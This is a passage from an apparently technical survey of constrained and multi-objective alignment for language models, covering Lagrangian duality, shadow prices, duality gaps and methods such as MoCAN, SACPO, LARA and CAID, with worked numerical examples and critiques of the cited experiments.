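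The average reward is now 0.858 and the KL divergence is 0.250, so the objective is 0.608. On the dual side, Z is (0.413 + 3.718)/3 = 1.377. Its logarithm is 0.320 and λ times the limit is 0.288, so the dual value is also 0.608, as it must be by the proof.

### What the multiplier measures

At the optimum, λ is the rate at which the objective falls as the limit gets tighter. Economists call this a shadow price. In the example, tightening the limit from 0.10 to 0.09 lowers the objective by 0.0294, while loosening it to 0.11 raises the objective by 0.0283. Multiplying λ by 0.01 predicts 0.0288 for both. The prediction is always a lower bound on the loss from tightening and an upper bound on the gain from loosening, because changing the limit by δ with λ fixed changes g by exactly λδ, and g at any λ ≥ 0 is still an upper bound on the new optimum.

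The optimal multiplier λ rises as the limit tightens, from 3.63 at a limit of 0.05 to 5.28 at a limit of 0.01. At a limit of 0, strict feasibility fails because no policy can stay below the limit. The best policy then never gives A and has an objective of 0.215. The dual function approaches this value as λ grows, but no finite λ reaches it. A finite multiplier can therefore only approximate a ban on a response that the reference model sometimes gives.

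Wachi and colleagues show that the optimal λ is at most the objective any strictly feasible policy gives up, compared with the constrained optimum, divided by that policy's slack. In the example, the best policy that never gives A has an objective of 0.215 and a slack of 0.1, so λ is at most (0.608 − 0.215)/0.1, or about 3.9. The bound is very large when the limit only just admits a strictly feasible policy.

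For the company's assistant, the four Lagrange multipliers would show which requirement would reduce helpfulness the most if tightened slightly. They are comparable only when the constrained quantities have the same units, such as percentage points.

### Zero gap without a KL penalty

Classical constrained reinforcement learning has no reference model or KL penalty, and the agent takes many actions in sequence. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero in this setting too. They assume bounded rewards, strict feasibility and an unrestricted choice of policy.

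This is less obvious than the result for single responses, because rewards are not linear in the probabilities of individual actions. Suppose an agent earns 1 for turning left at two junctions in a row, and a right turn ends the run. Always turning left earns 1, and always turning right earns 0. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities gives an agent that turns left half the time at each junction and earns only 1/4 on average.

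The proof instead averages how often each policy visits each situation and takes each action there. Rewards are linear in these frequencies, and the set of possible frequencies is convex. In the example, the policy with the averaged frequencies turns left half the time at the first junction and always at the second, because only the left-turning agent reaches the second. It earns 1/2, the same as an equal mixture of the two policies. The same issue arises when a language model chooses one token at a time, and the proof above avoids it by mixing the probabilities of whole responses.

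Without a KL penalty, however, knowing the optimal Lagrange multiplier may not be enough to find the optimal policy. If β is 0 in the three-response example, the optimal policy gives A 10% of the time and B 90%, for a reward of 1.1. The optimal multiplier is 1, and the dual value is also 1.1. With that multiplier, A and B both have a net reward of 1, so a policy that always gives A also maximises the Lagrangian, even though it far exceeds the limit. The KL penalty prevents this by making the maximiser unique.

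### Computing the prices before training

Instead of adjusting the prices during training, Huang and colleagues use the closed form to find them first. Their method for developers who already have scorers, MoCAN, has three steps:

1. The reference model writes many responses to each prompt, and the reward and safety models score them.
2. A standard optimiser finds the prices that minimise the estimate of g. To estimate the average cost at a given price, it weights each stored response by exp(s/β) and normalises the weights within each prompt.
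3. A program uses the net reward to label pairs of responses, drawing the preferred one at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities. DPO then trains the model once on these labels.

The second step takes little compute because g is convex and has one variable per requirement. If the developer changes a limit or β, they can reuse the stored scores and repeat only the last two steps.

The experiments started from the same reproduction of Alpaca-7B as Safe RLHF and used that project's first reward and cost models as scorers. The only constraint set a minimum improvement, or margin, in the average safety score over the reference model. Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, calculated λ for eight margins and trained a model with each λ. They then compared the improvement the dual function predicted with the improvement on test prompts.

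| λ | Predicted improvement | Measured improvement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions are within the measured interval, and in the other two cases the trained model was slightly safer than predicted. This is a good result because the theory assumes any policy is available, whereas the real model was a 7-billion-parameter network trained with small add-on matrices. However, the test covers only one requirement, and the same safety model was used to compute the Lagrange multiplier and to measure the outcome. The test therefore shows that training reached the intended score, but not that the score measures safety correctly.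 In a separate evaluation judged by GPT-4 Turbo, MoCAN's models were safer than those from the other methods compared at any given level of helpfulness.

The calculation's weak point is its reliance on a sample of responses. With β = 0.1, as in these experiments, a response gets about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times the weight of one whose net reward is one point lower, so the estimate for each prompt depends on the few best responses in its sample. If none of the sampled responses is both safe and helpful, the calculation has to raise λ further to reach the margin. Huang and colleagues found that λ came out too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict margins, whereas 600 prompts were enough for reasonably large margins.

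Errors in the scorers matter more as the trained model moves away from the reference model, because it may favour responses on which nobody has checked the scorers. Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting constraint violation is at most proportional to the safety model's error on the reference model's responses, with a factor that grows with the distance between the two models.

The second method, PeCAN, is for developers who have preference data but no scorers. It first trains one model for helpfulness and one for each safety requirement, using DPO. As in PD-DPO, the log-probabilities of these models then replace the scorers, up to a constant for each prompt. These unknown constants would make an absolute limit meaningless, but they cancel when the requirement is an improvement over the reference model. PeCAN then computes the Lagrange multiplier for each requirement and runs DPO a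 final time. For the company's four requirements, this would take six DPO runs.

PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN in GPT-4 Turbo's evaluation. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the log-probabilities, which predicted human preferences less reliably than the dedicated scorers did.

Each training run took about 15 hours on one 48 GB graphics processor. Huang and colleagues estimate that this saves at least 25% compared with earlier constrained methods, but they had to guess the running time of Safe RLHF, and the hardware and datasets differed. The more certain advantage is that the method needs no training runs to search for the Lagrange multiplier.

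### Aligning to one requirement after another

The exponential in the closed form splits into factors:

exp((r − λc)/β) = exp(r/β)·exp(−λc/β).

Multiplying the reference model by the first factor gives the optimal model for helpfulness alone, and multiplying that model by the second gives the constrained optimum. SACPO, the method of Wachi and colleagues, therefore trains in two stages. It aligns the model for helpfulness with a KL strength of β, then uses the result as the new reference model and aligns it for safety with a KL strength of β/λ. Each additional requirement adds a stage with its own Lagrange multiplier.

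The order of the stages does not matter in theory, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. In the three-response example, the helpfulness stage gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The safety stage then multiplies the probability of A by exp(−2.884) = 0.056, and rescaling gives 0.100, 0.658 and 0.242. If the safety stage comes first, it gives 0.027, 0.486 and 0.486. Multiplying these by e², e and 1 and rescaling gives the same final policy. The argument depends on this particular KL divergence, since other measures of distance do not produce an exponential.

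Separate stages let developers combine different training methods and datasets that have no prompts in common. Besides DPO, Wachi and colleagues used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a "desirable" or "undesirable" label for each response, not a comparison between two. They started from the reproduced Alpaca-7B and trained on more than 30,000 labelled pairs from the Safe RLHF project. GPT-4 judged helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. Models aligned with DPO or KTO for helpfulness and then with DPO for safety beat Safe RLHF on both measures. Using KTO for the safety stage worked much worse, and the researchers could not explain why.

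Reversing the order usually gave comparable models, but Wachi and colleagues saw a noticeable difference when safety came first and the second stage had a KL strength of 0.01. They suspect errors in the DPO training or limits on what the network can represent. A simpler explanation may be that the two orders had different target policies. The first stage had a KL strength of 0.1 when it was for helpfulness and 0.01 when it was for safety, so the two orders had the same target only if the helpfulness stage used 0.1 and the safety stage 0.01. The setting with the noticeable difference used 0.01 for both, and no helpfulness-first model had that target, so the experiment does not really test whether order matters.

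SACPO does not calculate λ, so the researchers tried a range of values for β/λ, which brings back the search over weights. To shorten that search, they trained one safety model with a deliberately high λ and averaged its network weights with those of the helpful model in different proportions. The policy for an intermediate λ is a geometric average of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. Averaging network weights only approximates this policy, but in the experiments it gave a better trade-off than averaging the weights of a purely helpful model and a purely safe one.

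### Applying the price at decoding time

A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and apply the Lagrange multiplier λ when the model responds. Chittepu and colleagues do this with Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), which computes λ from stored responses, much as MoCAN does, and passes the net reward r − λc to an existing decoding method. The simplest is Best-of-N, in which the model writes N responses and a program returns the one with the highest score. When the limit changes, the developer only has to recompute λ. But with Best-of-N, every user request requires generating and scoring N responses.

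The calibration used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. Average cost falls steadily as λ rises, so a binary search finds the required λ. Repeating the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data takes about two minutes. Chittepu and colleagues took the 97.5th percentile of the resulting λ values to be cautious in case users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts.

The results for Llama-3.2-3B with Best-of-20 show how the price behaves near the edge of feasibility:

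| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | infeasible |

The first limit does not reduce helpfulness because the most helpful responses already meet it. Moving the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 increases the Lagrange multiplier tenfold. At −5.00 the calculation fails, since even choosing the safest of 20 samples for every prompt would not bring the average that low. A fine-tuned model could still meet this limit if it made safe responses common that the base model almost never samples.

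Chittepu and colleagues overstate the case when they describe λ as an exact solution for Best-of-N. The optimal policy samples responses with probability proportional to π_ref·exp(s/β), whereas Best-of-N always returns the highest-scoring sample. Suppose the limit on A in the three-response example were 0.5. The correct λ is then 0.69, which leaves A with a net reward of 1.31, still ahead of B at 1. Best-of-20 would return A more than 99.9% of the time and break the limit. The table suggests that this problem was small in practice, probably because the errors average out over many prompts with varied responses, though they are not guaranteed to.

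The theoretical guarantee for the calibration is also weak. It bounds the error in λ, and the bound shrinks with more prompts and responses, but one of its terms contains an exponential. With β = 1, scores of up to 5 and multipliers of up to 2, that exponential is e⁶⁰, so no realistic sample would make the bound useful.

On 1,024 test prompts, separate reward and cost models rated Best-of-20 with the calibrated λ as more helpful than SafeDPO (a variant of DPO for safety-constrained alignment) and about as harmless. Safe RLHF had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, changing λ made little difference to either rating. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a 0.73 correlation, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. This explanation is plausible, but the scoring models may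 also respond to differences that matter little to people. Human ratings would help settle the question.

LARA can also steer a model token by token, but λ is then only a heuristic. The optimal probability of the next token depends on the net rewards of every possible continuation, and no decoder can add them all up. Two of the three token-level methods in the tests scored each partial response with a reward model, and both did poorly on helpfulness. The third, CD-Q, trains a network to predict the finished response's reward, and it performed best of the three.

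## When the duality gap persists

Suppose a developer can choose among only three models and the average cost may not exceed 0.5. The rewards below include the KL penalty, and the last three columns show the Lagrangian, reward − λ(cost − 0.5), for three values of λ.

| Model | Reward | Cost | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Restrictive | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
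| Intermediate | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The intermediate model is the best one that meets the limit, so the constrained optimum is 0.4. The highest entry in each column is an upper bound on that optimum. The lowest of these bounds is 0.5, at λ = 1, which leaves a duality gap of 0.1. Strict feasibility holds because the restrictive model is well under the limit, but convexity fails because no available model has the average behaviour of the permissive and restrictive ones.

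Training can't find the intermediate model by adjusting the multiplier λ, because that model never has the highest Lagrangian. With a step size of 0.3 and λ starting at 0, the first seven steps select the permissive model and raise λ to 1.05. After that, training alternates between the restrictive and permissive models. Over 100 steps, it selects the permissive model 53 times and the restrictive model 47 times.

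Choosing between the permissive and restrictive models by coin flip for each request would give an average reward of 0.5 and an average cost of 0.5. This mixture meets the limit, and its score equals the dual value. In general, the dual value is the best score that random mixtures of the available models can reach, if the KL penalty is calculated separately for each model. The duality gap is therefore how much score the developer loses by having to ship a single model.

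### Why network weights leave gaps

Averaging the weights of two networks does not average their probabilities. In a toy model with one weight θ, the odds of answering a harmless request are e^(2θ), and the odds of answering a dangerous one are e^θ/9.

| θ | Harmless requests answered | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| −0.75 | 18% | 5% |
| −2.5 | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| −5 | 0.005% | 0.07% |

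The average of θ = 0 and θ = −5 is θ = −2.5, which refuses nearly everything. If the limit on dangerous help is 5%, the best single setting is θ = −0.75, which answers 18% of harmless requests. A coin flip between θ = 0 and a model that refuses everything also gives dangerous help in 5% of cases but answers 25% of harmless requests. The duality gap in this example is about 7 percentage points.

The gap arises because the same weight controls both behaviours. A real network has billions of weights and can adjust the two more independently. It can also imitate a mixture, because it samples its first token at random and can make the rest of the response depend on that token. If one network imitated the mixture perfectly, it would have the same average scores, and the gap would disappear. The size of the gap therefore depends on how closely the network can match the policies that the constrained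 problem requires.

### Theory for constrained learning

In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) defined the goal of learning from a sample when requirements must hold on average. With high probability, the learner's objective should be within ε of the constrained optimum, and no average should exceed its limit by more than ε. The problem is non-convex in a network's weights, so its duality gap may not be zero. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore compared the network's dual value with the optimum over a larger class of functions, which the network only approximates.

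They also argued that imposing the limits on sample averages works whenever ordinary learning from samples does. The later *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample with two candidate settings, one with half the loss of the other. Both meet the true limits, but the better one has no slack. Any sampling error makes it appear to break a limit, so the learner almost always returns the worse setting. The paper's guarantees therefore assume some slack, which also keeps the multipliers bounded.

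As a step towards those guarantees, the 2021 paper proves that the duality gap over the larger class of functions is zero even for losses that are not convex, such as a plain count of errors. Besides strict feasibility, this result requires a finite set of labels and two further conditions:

- The data are non-atomic, meaning that no single input has positive probability within a label's distribution.
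- The class of functions is decomposable. If two functions belong to it, so does any function that follows one of them on some inputs and the other on the rest.

These conditions let a developer replace the coin flip with a division of the inputs. In the three-model example, a combined model could follow the permissive model on half the inputs and the restrictive model on the other half. If the halves are representative, the combined model has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0.5 without randomness. Such a division always exists when no single input has positive probability.

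Prompts are strings of tokens, so a common prompt has positive probability and the first condition, strictly speaking, fails. This doesn't matter for ordinary fine-tuning, because problem (a) is already convex over all possible policies. The result is more relevant to systems that return one fixed answer per input, such as a classifier that screens requests.

Chamon and colleagues bound the duality gap for a real network by a multiple of ν, the parametrisation gap. This factor grows with the multipliers, so approximation errors matter more when meeting the limits does more harm to the main objective.

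### A bound for language models

Zhang and colleagues derive a similar bound for problem (a). They assume that for every policy π, some setting of the network's weights comes within ν of it on every prompt. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' response probabilities. Their KL divergences from the reference model may also differ by at most ν. The duality gap is then at most

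(M + β + M‖λ‖₁)·ν.

M is the largest absolute value of the reward or of any constraint's margin for a single response, where the margin is the distance from the limit. β is the strength of the KL penalty. ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for slightly tightened limits. The bound follows in four steps:

1. Tighten every limit by Mν and take the best policy in distribution space. By the shadow-price argument, this lowers the objective by at most Mν‖λ‖₁.
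2. Choose a network within ν of that policy. Its average costs differ from the policy's by at most Mν, so it meets the original limits.
3. The network's average reward is lower by at most Mν, and its KL penalty is higher by at most βν. The best feasible network is therefore within (M + β + M‖λ‖₁)ν of the best conceivable policy.
4. The network's dual value lies between these two optima. It is never below the best feasible network, and it cannot exceed the dual value over all policies, which equals the best policy's objective because the gap there is zero.

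Zhang and colleagues plot safety scores that range from about −50 to 30. With M = 50, β = 0.1 and one multiplier of 1, the bound is about 100ν. Guaranteeing a gap of at most one reward point therefore requires ν to be at most 0.01, which means the network can misplace at most half a percent of the probability on any prompt.

No real network can satisfy the assumption for every policy. Consider the policies that give each three-token prompt a fixed answer of "yes" or "no". A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion such prompts, and so 2 to the power of 33 trillion such policies. A network with 7 billion 16-bit weights has at most 2 to the power of 112 billion settings. A setting at a distance below 1 from one of these policies gives that policy's answer more than half the time on every prompt, so it cannot be this close to a second policy. Most of the policies therefore have no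 setting this close to them, and ν is at least 1. The theorem then does not apply, because it requires an average margin greater than Mν, and no margin exceeds M.

Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption by citing a theorem that transformers can approximate any function. But the theorem assumes the network can be as large as the function requires, whereas a developer's network has a fixed size.

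The proof needs only a much weaker assumption, that the network can approximate a few policies, such as the best one under the tightened limits. These policies all reweight the reference model's responses by the exponential of a net reward, so they are much closer to what fine-tuning normally produces. If ν is defined over only these policies, it could be small.

Zhang and colleagues do not measure ν for either language model they train, and Chamon and colleagues say their version of it is often hard to estimate. A developer could measure a related quantity, though. By the closed form in the previous section, a policy's Lagrangian at multiplier λ falls short of the maximum by exactly β·KL(π ‖ π_λ), where π_λ is the ideal policy at that multiplier. The developer can estimate the maximum from the reference model's scored responses, and the trained model's Lagrangian from its own responses.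 The difference is the shortfall, although it includes errors from imperfect training. At β = 0.1 the developer would also need many responses per prompt, because too few make the estimated maximum too low.

### A small gap can still produce a bad model

If the intermediate model in the three-model example had a reward of 0.49, the duality gap would be only 0.01, but maximising the Lagrangian would still select one of the other two models. One exceeds the limit by 0.5 and the other has no reward. Primal recovery is the problem of finding a good model once the optimal Lagrange multiplier is known.

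The KL penalty helps because it gives the Lagrangian a single maximiser in distribution space. Zhang and colleagues use this to bound the errors of the network trained at a given price, building on constrained learning theory that includes work by Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024). If the price is the optimal one for distribution space, as in the one-shot method of Huang and colleagues, each average constraint score differs from that of the ideal policy by at most

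√(2·L·(M + β + M‖λ‖₁)·ν).

L is the greatest curvature of the dual function. With one constraint, the curvature is the variance of the constraint score under the ideal policy, averaged over prompts and divided by β. The bound contains a square root because the Lagrangian is flat near its maximum. A constraint error of size e lowers the Lagrangian by at least e²/(2L), so a network can come very close to the maximum and still have a large constraint error.

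Suppose the safety scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 5 and β is 0.1, so the curvature is 25/0.1 = 250. If the Lagrangian falls short by one point, the average safety score could be off by as much as √500, or 22 points. Reducing this maximum error to one point would require a ν of about 0.00002 in the earlier example. The theorem is therefore useful for showing how the error depends on ν and β, but not for certifying a particular model.

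When there are several limits, it is possible that none of the models tied at the optimal Lagrange multipliers is feasible. With one limit, at least one tied model meets it, as the restrictive model does above. With two, one tied model might break only the privacy limit and the other only the harassment limit. If an equal mixture of them meets both limits exactly, the multipliers are optimal, but neither model is feasible. Zhang and colleagues claim in their proof that a feasible maximiser always exists, but their argument works only for one limit. The bound on the duality gap does not depend on that claim.

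Chamon and colleagues found that recovery caused few problems in practice. They trained a ResNet18 image classifier with a limit on its average loss on deliberately altered images. The multiplier rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5. They then continued training the model without the constraint. It became less robust to the alterations, but remained more robust than a model trained from a random start without the constraint. The high early multiplier had apparently moved the network to a region that ordinary training does not reach. A fixed weight equal to the final multiplier might therefore have produced a different model, even if the duality gap was small.

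### Correcting the price with the trained model

The one-shot method computes the Lagrange multipliers as if the network could represent any policy. Constrained Alignment via Iterative Dualization (CAID), by Zhang and colleagues, instead adjusts them using the network's measured performance. In each round, it measures the current model's average scores, updates the multipliers and runs DPO on pairs labelled with the new net reward, much as C-DPO does.

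CAID searches for the multiplier that is best for the network rather than the one that is best for an ideal policy. It cannot remove a duality gap, since no multiplier selects the intermediate model in the three-model example. CAID's theoretical error bound is also at least twice the one-shot bound when the multipliers are equal, because CAID's multiplier can itself be inaccurate. However, both are only upper bounds, and CAID performed better in the experiments.

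The first experiment used the same setup as Huang and colleagues' one-shot experiments, with the reproduced Alpaca-7B, the same scorers and a required improvement in average safety. CAID started from the Lagrange multiplier found by the one-shot method and trained for four rounds of one DPO epoch each, while the one-shot model trained for four epochs with the multiplier fixed. Each multiplier update used 64 responses to each of 600 prompts. CAID took about six hours per model, two and a half hours longer than the one-shot method.

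| Required safety improvement | One-shot: safety | CAID: safety | One-shot: helpfulness | CAID: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 3.47 | 7.33 | 9.27 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 3.47 | 7.48 | 9.27 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 5.76 | 7.25 | 9.77 |
| 6 | 5.23 | 6.15 | 8.43 | 8.85 |
| 7 | 6.50 | 7.14 | 6.93 | 8.63 |
| 8 | 9.29 | 8.73 | 4.39 | 7.04 |
| 9 | 9.57 | 11.42 | 4.27 | 6.88 |

All entries are improvements over the reference model. CAID met six of the seven requirements, and the one-shot method met two. CAID's safety improvement differed from the target by an average of 0.74 points, compared with 1.52 for the one-shot method, and its models were more helpful at every threshold. But at a threshold of 9, CAID overshot by 2.4 points and the one-shot method by 0.6. The CAID results for thresholds 3 and 4 are identical to three decimal places, including the confidence intervals, so the paper may have reported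 the same model twice.

It's unclear how much of the difference comes from the parametrisation gap. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, which used the same β, the one-shot method came close to a predicted improvement of 2.82. In the CAID experiments, it improved by only 0.35 against a target of 3. The two papers probably differed in their training or in how they calculated the dual variables. CAID measures the current model's responses, so it would correct such errors whatever their cause.

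GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of responses and tended to rate CAID higher on both helpfulness and safety at most thresholds. Zhang and colleagues also used 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a collection of requests for attacking language models, and the same judge rated CAID safer at every threshold.

In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B for helpfulness while requiring minimum improvements in both harmlessness and humour. They tried 14 combinations of these minimums and tested each model on 2,000 prompts, with two responses to each. They conclude that the models generally satisfy both constraints, but by the average scores only 7 of the 14 do. In four of the other seven, the shortfall is within the 95% confidence interval. The remaining three are clear failures, shown here with two successes for comparison.

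| Required harmlessness, humour | Harmlessness reached | Humour reached | Helpfulness gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 1.11 |
| 0.30, 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| 0.30, 1.20 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 1.00, 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.21 | −0.02 |

The limits in all three failed cases were achievable, because the model trained for limits of 0.50 and 0.50 also meets the first two combinations and the one trained for 1.00 and 1.00 meets the third. Training ran for only three rounds, so the dual variables may not have converged, though a duality gap could also cause such failures. The paper does not report one-shot results for two limits, so the experiment does not show whether CAID's corrections help more with several requirements.

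### Shipping a mixture of models

A random mixture of models can reach the dual value even when no single model can. One way to get such a mixture is to draw a model at random from the whole training run, as described earlier as a remedy for oscillation. Chamon and colleagues prove that this mixture's objective is close to the constrained optimum and its average cost is close to the limit. In the 100-step run above, the average cost is 0.53, and a longer run would bring it closer to 0.5.

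With m limits, the mixture needs at most m + 1 of the models in the run, because the best mixture lies on a flat face of the set of achievable averages, and this face has at most m dimensions. The company with four safety requirements would need at most five. Research on fair classification, including work by Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2019), often uses mixtures for this reason.

Five copies of a small classifier are easy to store, but five separate language models of 7 billion parameters need about 70 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight. Small add-on matrices would reduce this, because the models could share their main weights.

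Randomness is a more serious problem for safety. Suppose the permissive model answers every dangerous request and the operator draws a model afresh each time. A user who makes the same request three times has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one answer. If the operator instead assigns each user one model permanently, half the users always have the permissive one. Both arrangements meet the average limit, but few companies would want to defend them. A single model with the same average could at least refuse the most dangerous requests every time.

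### Adding a quadratic penalty

The augmented Lagrangian can close the gap without a mixture. Hounie and colleagues use it to fine-tune language models with a separate limit for every example. For one average limit, the objective becomes

J(π) − α·max(0, E[c] − b + λ/(2α))² + λ²/(4α),

where α is a positive coefficient. With λ = 0, this is the ordinary objective minus α times the square of the violation. In the three-model example, the permissive model then scores 1 − 0.25α, the restrictive one 0 and the intermediate one 0.4. The permissive and intermediate models tie at α = 2.4, and above that value the intermediate model wins outright. The dual value is then 0.4, so the gap is zero.

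The ordinary Lagrangian improves the restrictive model's score for slack that the developer doesn't need. The new formula limits this improvement, which is zero when λ = 0. Pandit and colleagues' fixed penalty also doesn't improve a model's score for slack, and in this example it selects the intermediate model once its coefficient exceeds 1.2.

A good multiplier reduces the quadratic coefficient required. With λ = 1, any α above 0.4 is enough to select the intermediate model. The multiplier also removes the small violation that a purely quadratic penalty leaves. In the earlier example where dangerous help u should settle at 10%, α = 0.1 and λ = 0 put the optimum at 13.3%. The training program then updates the price:

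λ ← max(0, λ + 2α(E[c] − b)).

Further rounds of training and updating give 11.1%, 10.4% and 10.1%, with no increase in α.

The formula is easy to apply in gradient training, where the slope of the quadratic term acts as a weight of max(0, λ + 2α(E[c] − b)) on the average cost. Apart from the clipping, this weight is the usual multiplier λ plus the proportional term of a PID controller. Besides reducing oscillation, the proportional term can therefore make training settle on a model that no constant weight would produce.

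In the one-weight model, for example, the slopes of helpfulness and cost balance at θ = −0.75 when λ is about 6.3, but this point is a local minimum of the Lagrangian. With λ fixed at this value, training drifts towards refusing everything if it starts slightly below θ = −0.75, and to about 8% dangerous help if it starts slightly above. With λ = 6.3 and α = 60, θ = −0.75 becomes the maximum.

Hounie and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance how large α must be. In their experiments, the results varied fairly little with α, and the augmented Lagrangian outperformed the ordinary one. Their guarantee also assumes that training finds the best model for each λ and α, which gradient descent on a large network may not do.

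The method is harder to combine with DPO because the penalty weight now depends on the current model's average cost, so the preferred response in a pair can change during training. A developer would have to measure the average and relabel the pairs repeatedly, losing the one-shot method's main advantage.

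## Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

The augmented Lagrangian can find models that no fixed weights would produce. How many good models fixed weights miss depends on the shape of the Pareto front. In distribution space, fixed weights miss none, because every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the objectives. But a real network's front may have stretches that no fixed weights can reach.

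### Positive weights lead to the front

Let f₁(π), …, f_k(π) be the scores of a policy π, where higher is better and costs count as negative scores. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) subtracts the KL penalty from every score, so a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1 contains the penalty exactly once. Problem (b) is then to maximise w₁f₁(π) + … + w_kf_k(π).

If every weight is positive, any policy π that maximises this sum is Pareto-optimal. If another policy dominated π, it would be at least as good on every score and better on at least one, so its weighted sum would be higher, which contradicts the choice of π. The proof doesn't depend on which policies are available, so it also applies to real networks, as long as training finds the true maximum.

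The proof fails if a weight is zero, because the dominating policy might be better only on the score with that weight. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) notes that the result is then guaranteed only to be weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better on every score. A company that gives needless refusals zero weight may get a model that refuses more often than it has to.

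The theorem applies to the scores after the KL penalty. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the constrained optimum has an average reward of 0.858 and gives A 10% of the time. A policy that always gives B has a reward of 1 and never gives A. It is better on both raw scores but much further from the reference model.

Flawed scorers can also undermine the guarantee. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) considers the case where the learned scores are mixtures of the true objectives. The guarantee holds if every true objective has a positive total weight. For example, a safety scorer might wrongly rate detailed answers as dangerous and return 0.8 times the true safety minus 0.3 times the true helpfulness. If the safety and helpfulness scores both have weight 1, true helpfulness has a total weight of 0.7. Raising the safety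 weight to 4 lowers that total to −0.2, and training then favours unhelpful answers.

### On a convex front, every point has weights

The converse is that each Pareto-optimal policy maximises the weighted sum for some choice of weights. This requires the attainable scores to form a convex set, and the proof resembles the one for the zero duality gap:

1. Collect the score vectors of all policies and add every vector that is worse. In distribution space this set is convex, for the same reasons as in the earlier proof.
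2. Take a Pareto-optimal policy π* with scores f*. No vector in the set is better on every score, so f* is on the edge of the set.
3. The flat supporting surface at f* gives weights, not all zero, for which w₁f₁ + … + w_kf_k is at most w₁f₁* + … + w_kf_k* everywhere in the set.
4. No weight can be negative. If one were, lowering the corresponding score would raise the total without limit, and the set contains vectors with arbitrarily low scores.

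So π* maximises the weighted sum with these weights. Some weights may be zero at the ends of the front, but the KL penalty makes the maximiser unique, and a unique maximiser is always Pareto-optimal. Jiang and colleagues extend the result to tasks with many steps by using the frequencies of situations and actions, as in the zero-gap proof for constrained reinforcement learning.

### Fixing the price or fixing the limit

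Dividing problem (b) by the reward weight w₀ gives a Lagrangian with multipliers λᵢ = wᵢ/w₀, so in distribution space weights and limits lead to the same Pareto-optimal policies. The division also changes the KL strength from β to β/w₀. When β is 0.1, w₀ = w₁ = 0.5 corresponds to λ₁ = 1 and a KL strength of 0.2, while w₀ = 0.2 and w₁ = 0.8 correspond to λ₁ = 4 and a KL strength of 0.5. Comparisons between a sweep over weights and a sweep over multipliers have to account for this change in KL strength.

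Fixing λ and fixing the limit give different results when something else changes, such as the reward model. Suppose a new reward model gives response A a reward of 3 instead of 2. If the developer keeps λ at 2.884, the probability of A rises from 10% to 23%. If the developer keeps the limit at 10%, λ rises to 3.884 and the probability of A stays the same.

Limits can also specify points that weights cannot. If a developer sets the limit on each cost to the value that a given Pareto-optimal policy attains, no other policy within those limits can have a higher reward, because it would dominate the first. This argument does not require convexity. However, it shows only that the right limits exist, and a developer who enforces them with an ordinary Lagrangian is again optimising a weighted sum.

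A policy that solves the constrained problem may not be Pareto-optimal if there are ties. For example, two models might be equally helpful and both meet a 10% limit on dangerous help, one at 10% and the other at 6%. *DARC* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing among candidate responses, claims that limiting one score and optimising the other always gives a Pareto-optimal choice, but its proof overlooks such ties. Adding a very small penalty on each constrained quantity to the objective breaks ties in favour of the better model.

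### Hollows and flat stretches

A front has a hollow where a mixture of two models beats every single model between them. The intermediate model in the earlier three-model example was in a hollow. For a continuous example, let helpfulness h and safety s range from 0 to 1, and suppose the best available models satisfy h = (1 − s)². The weighted sum is w(1 − s)² + (1 − w)s. Plotted against s, it curves upwards, so its maximum is at one end. The maximum is at h = 1 and s = 0 when w is above 0.5, and at h = 0 and s = 1 when w is below 0.5. All the models in between are Pareto-optimal, but no weight makes any of them the maximum.

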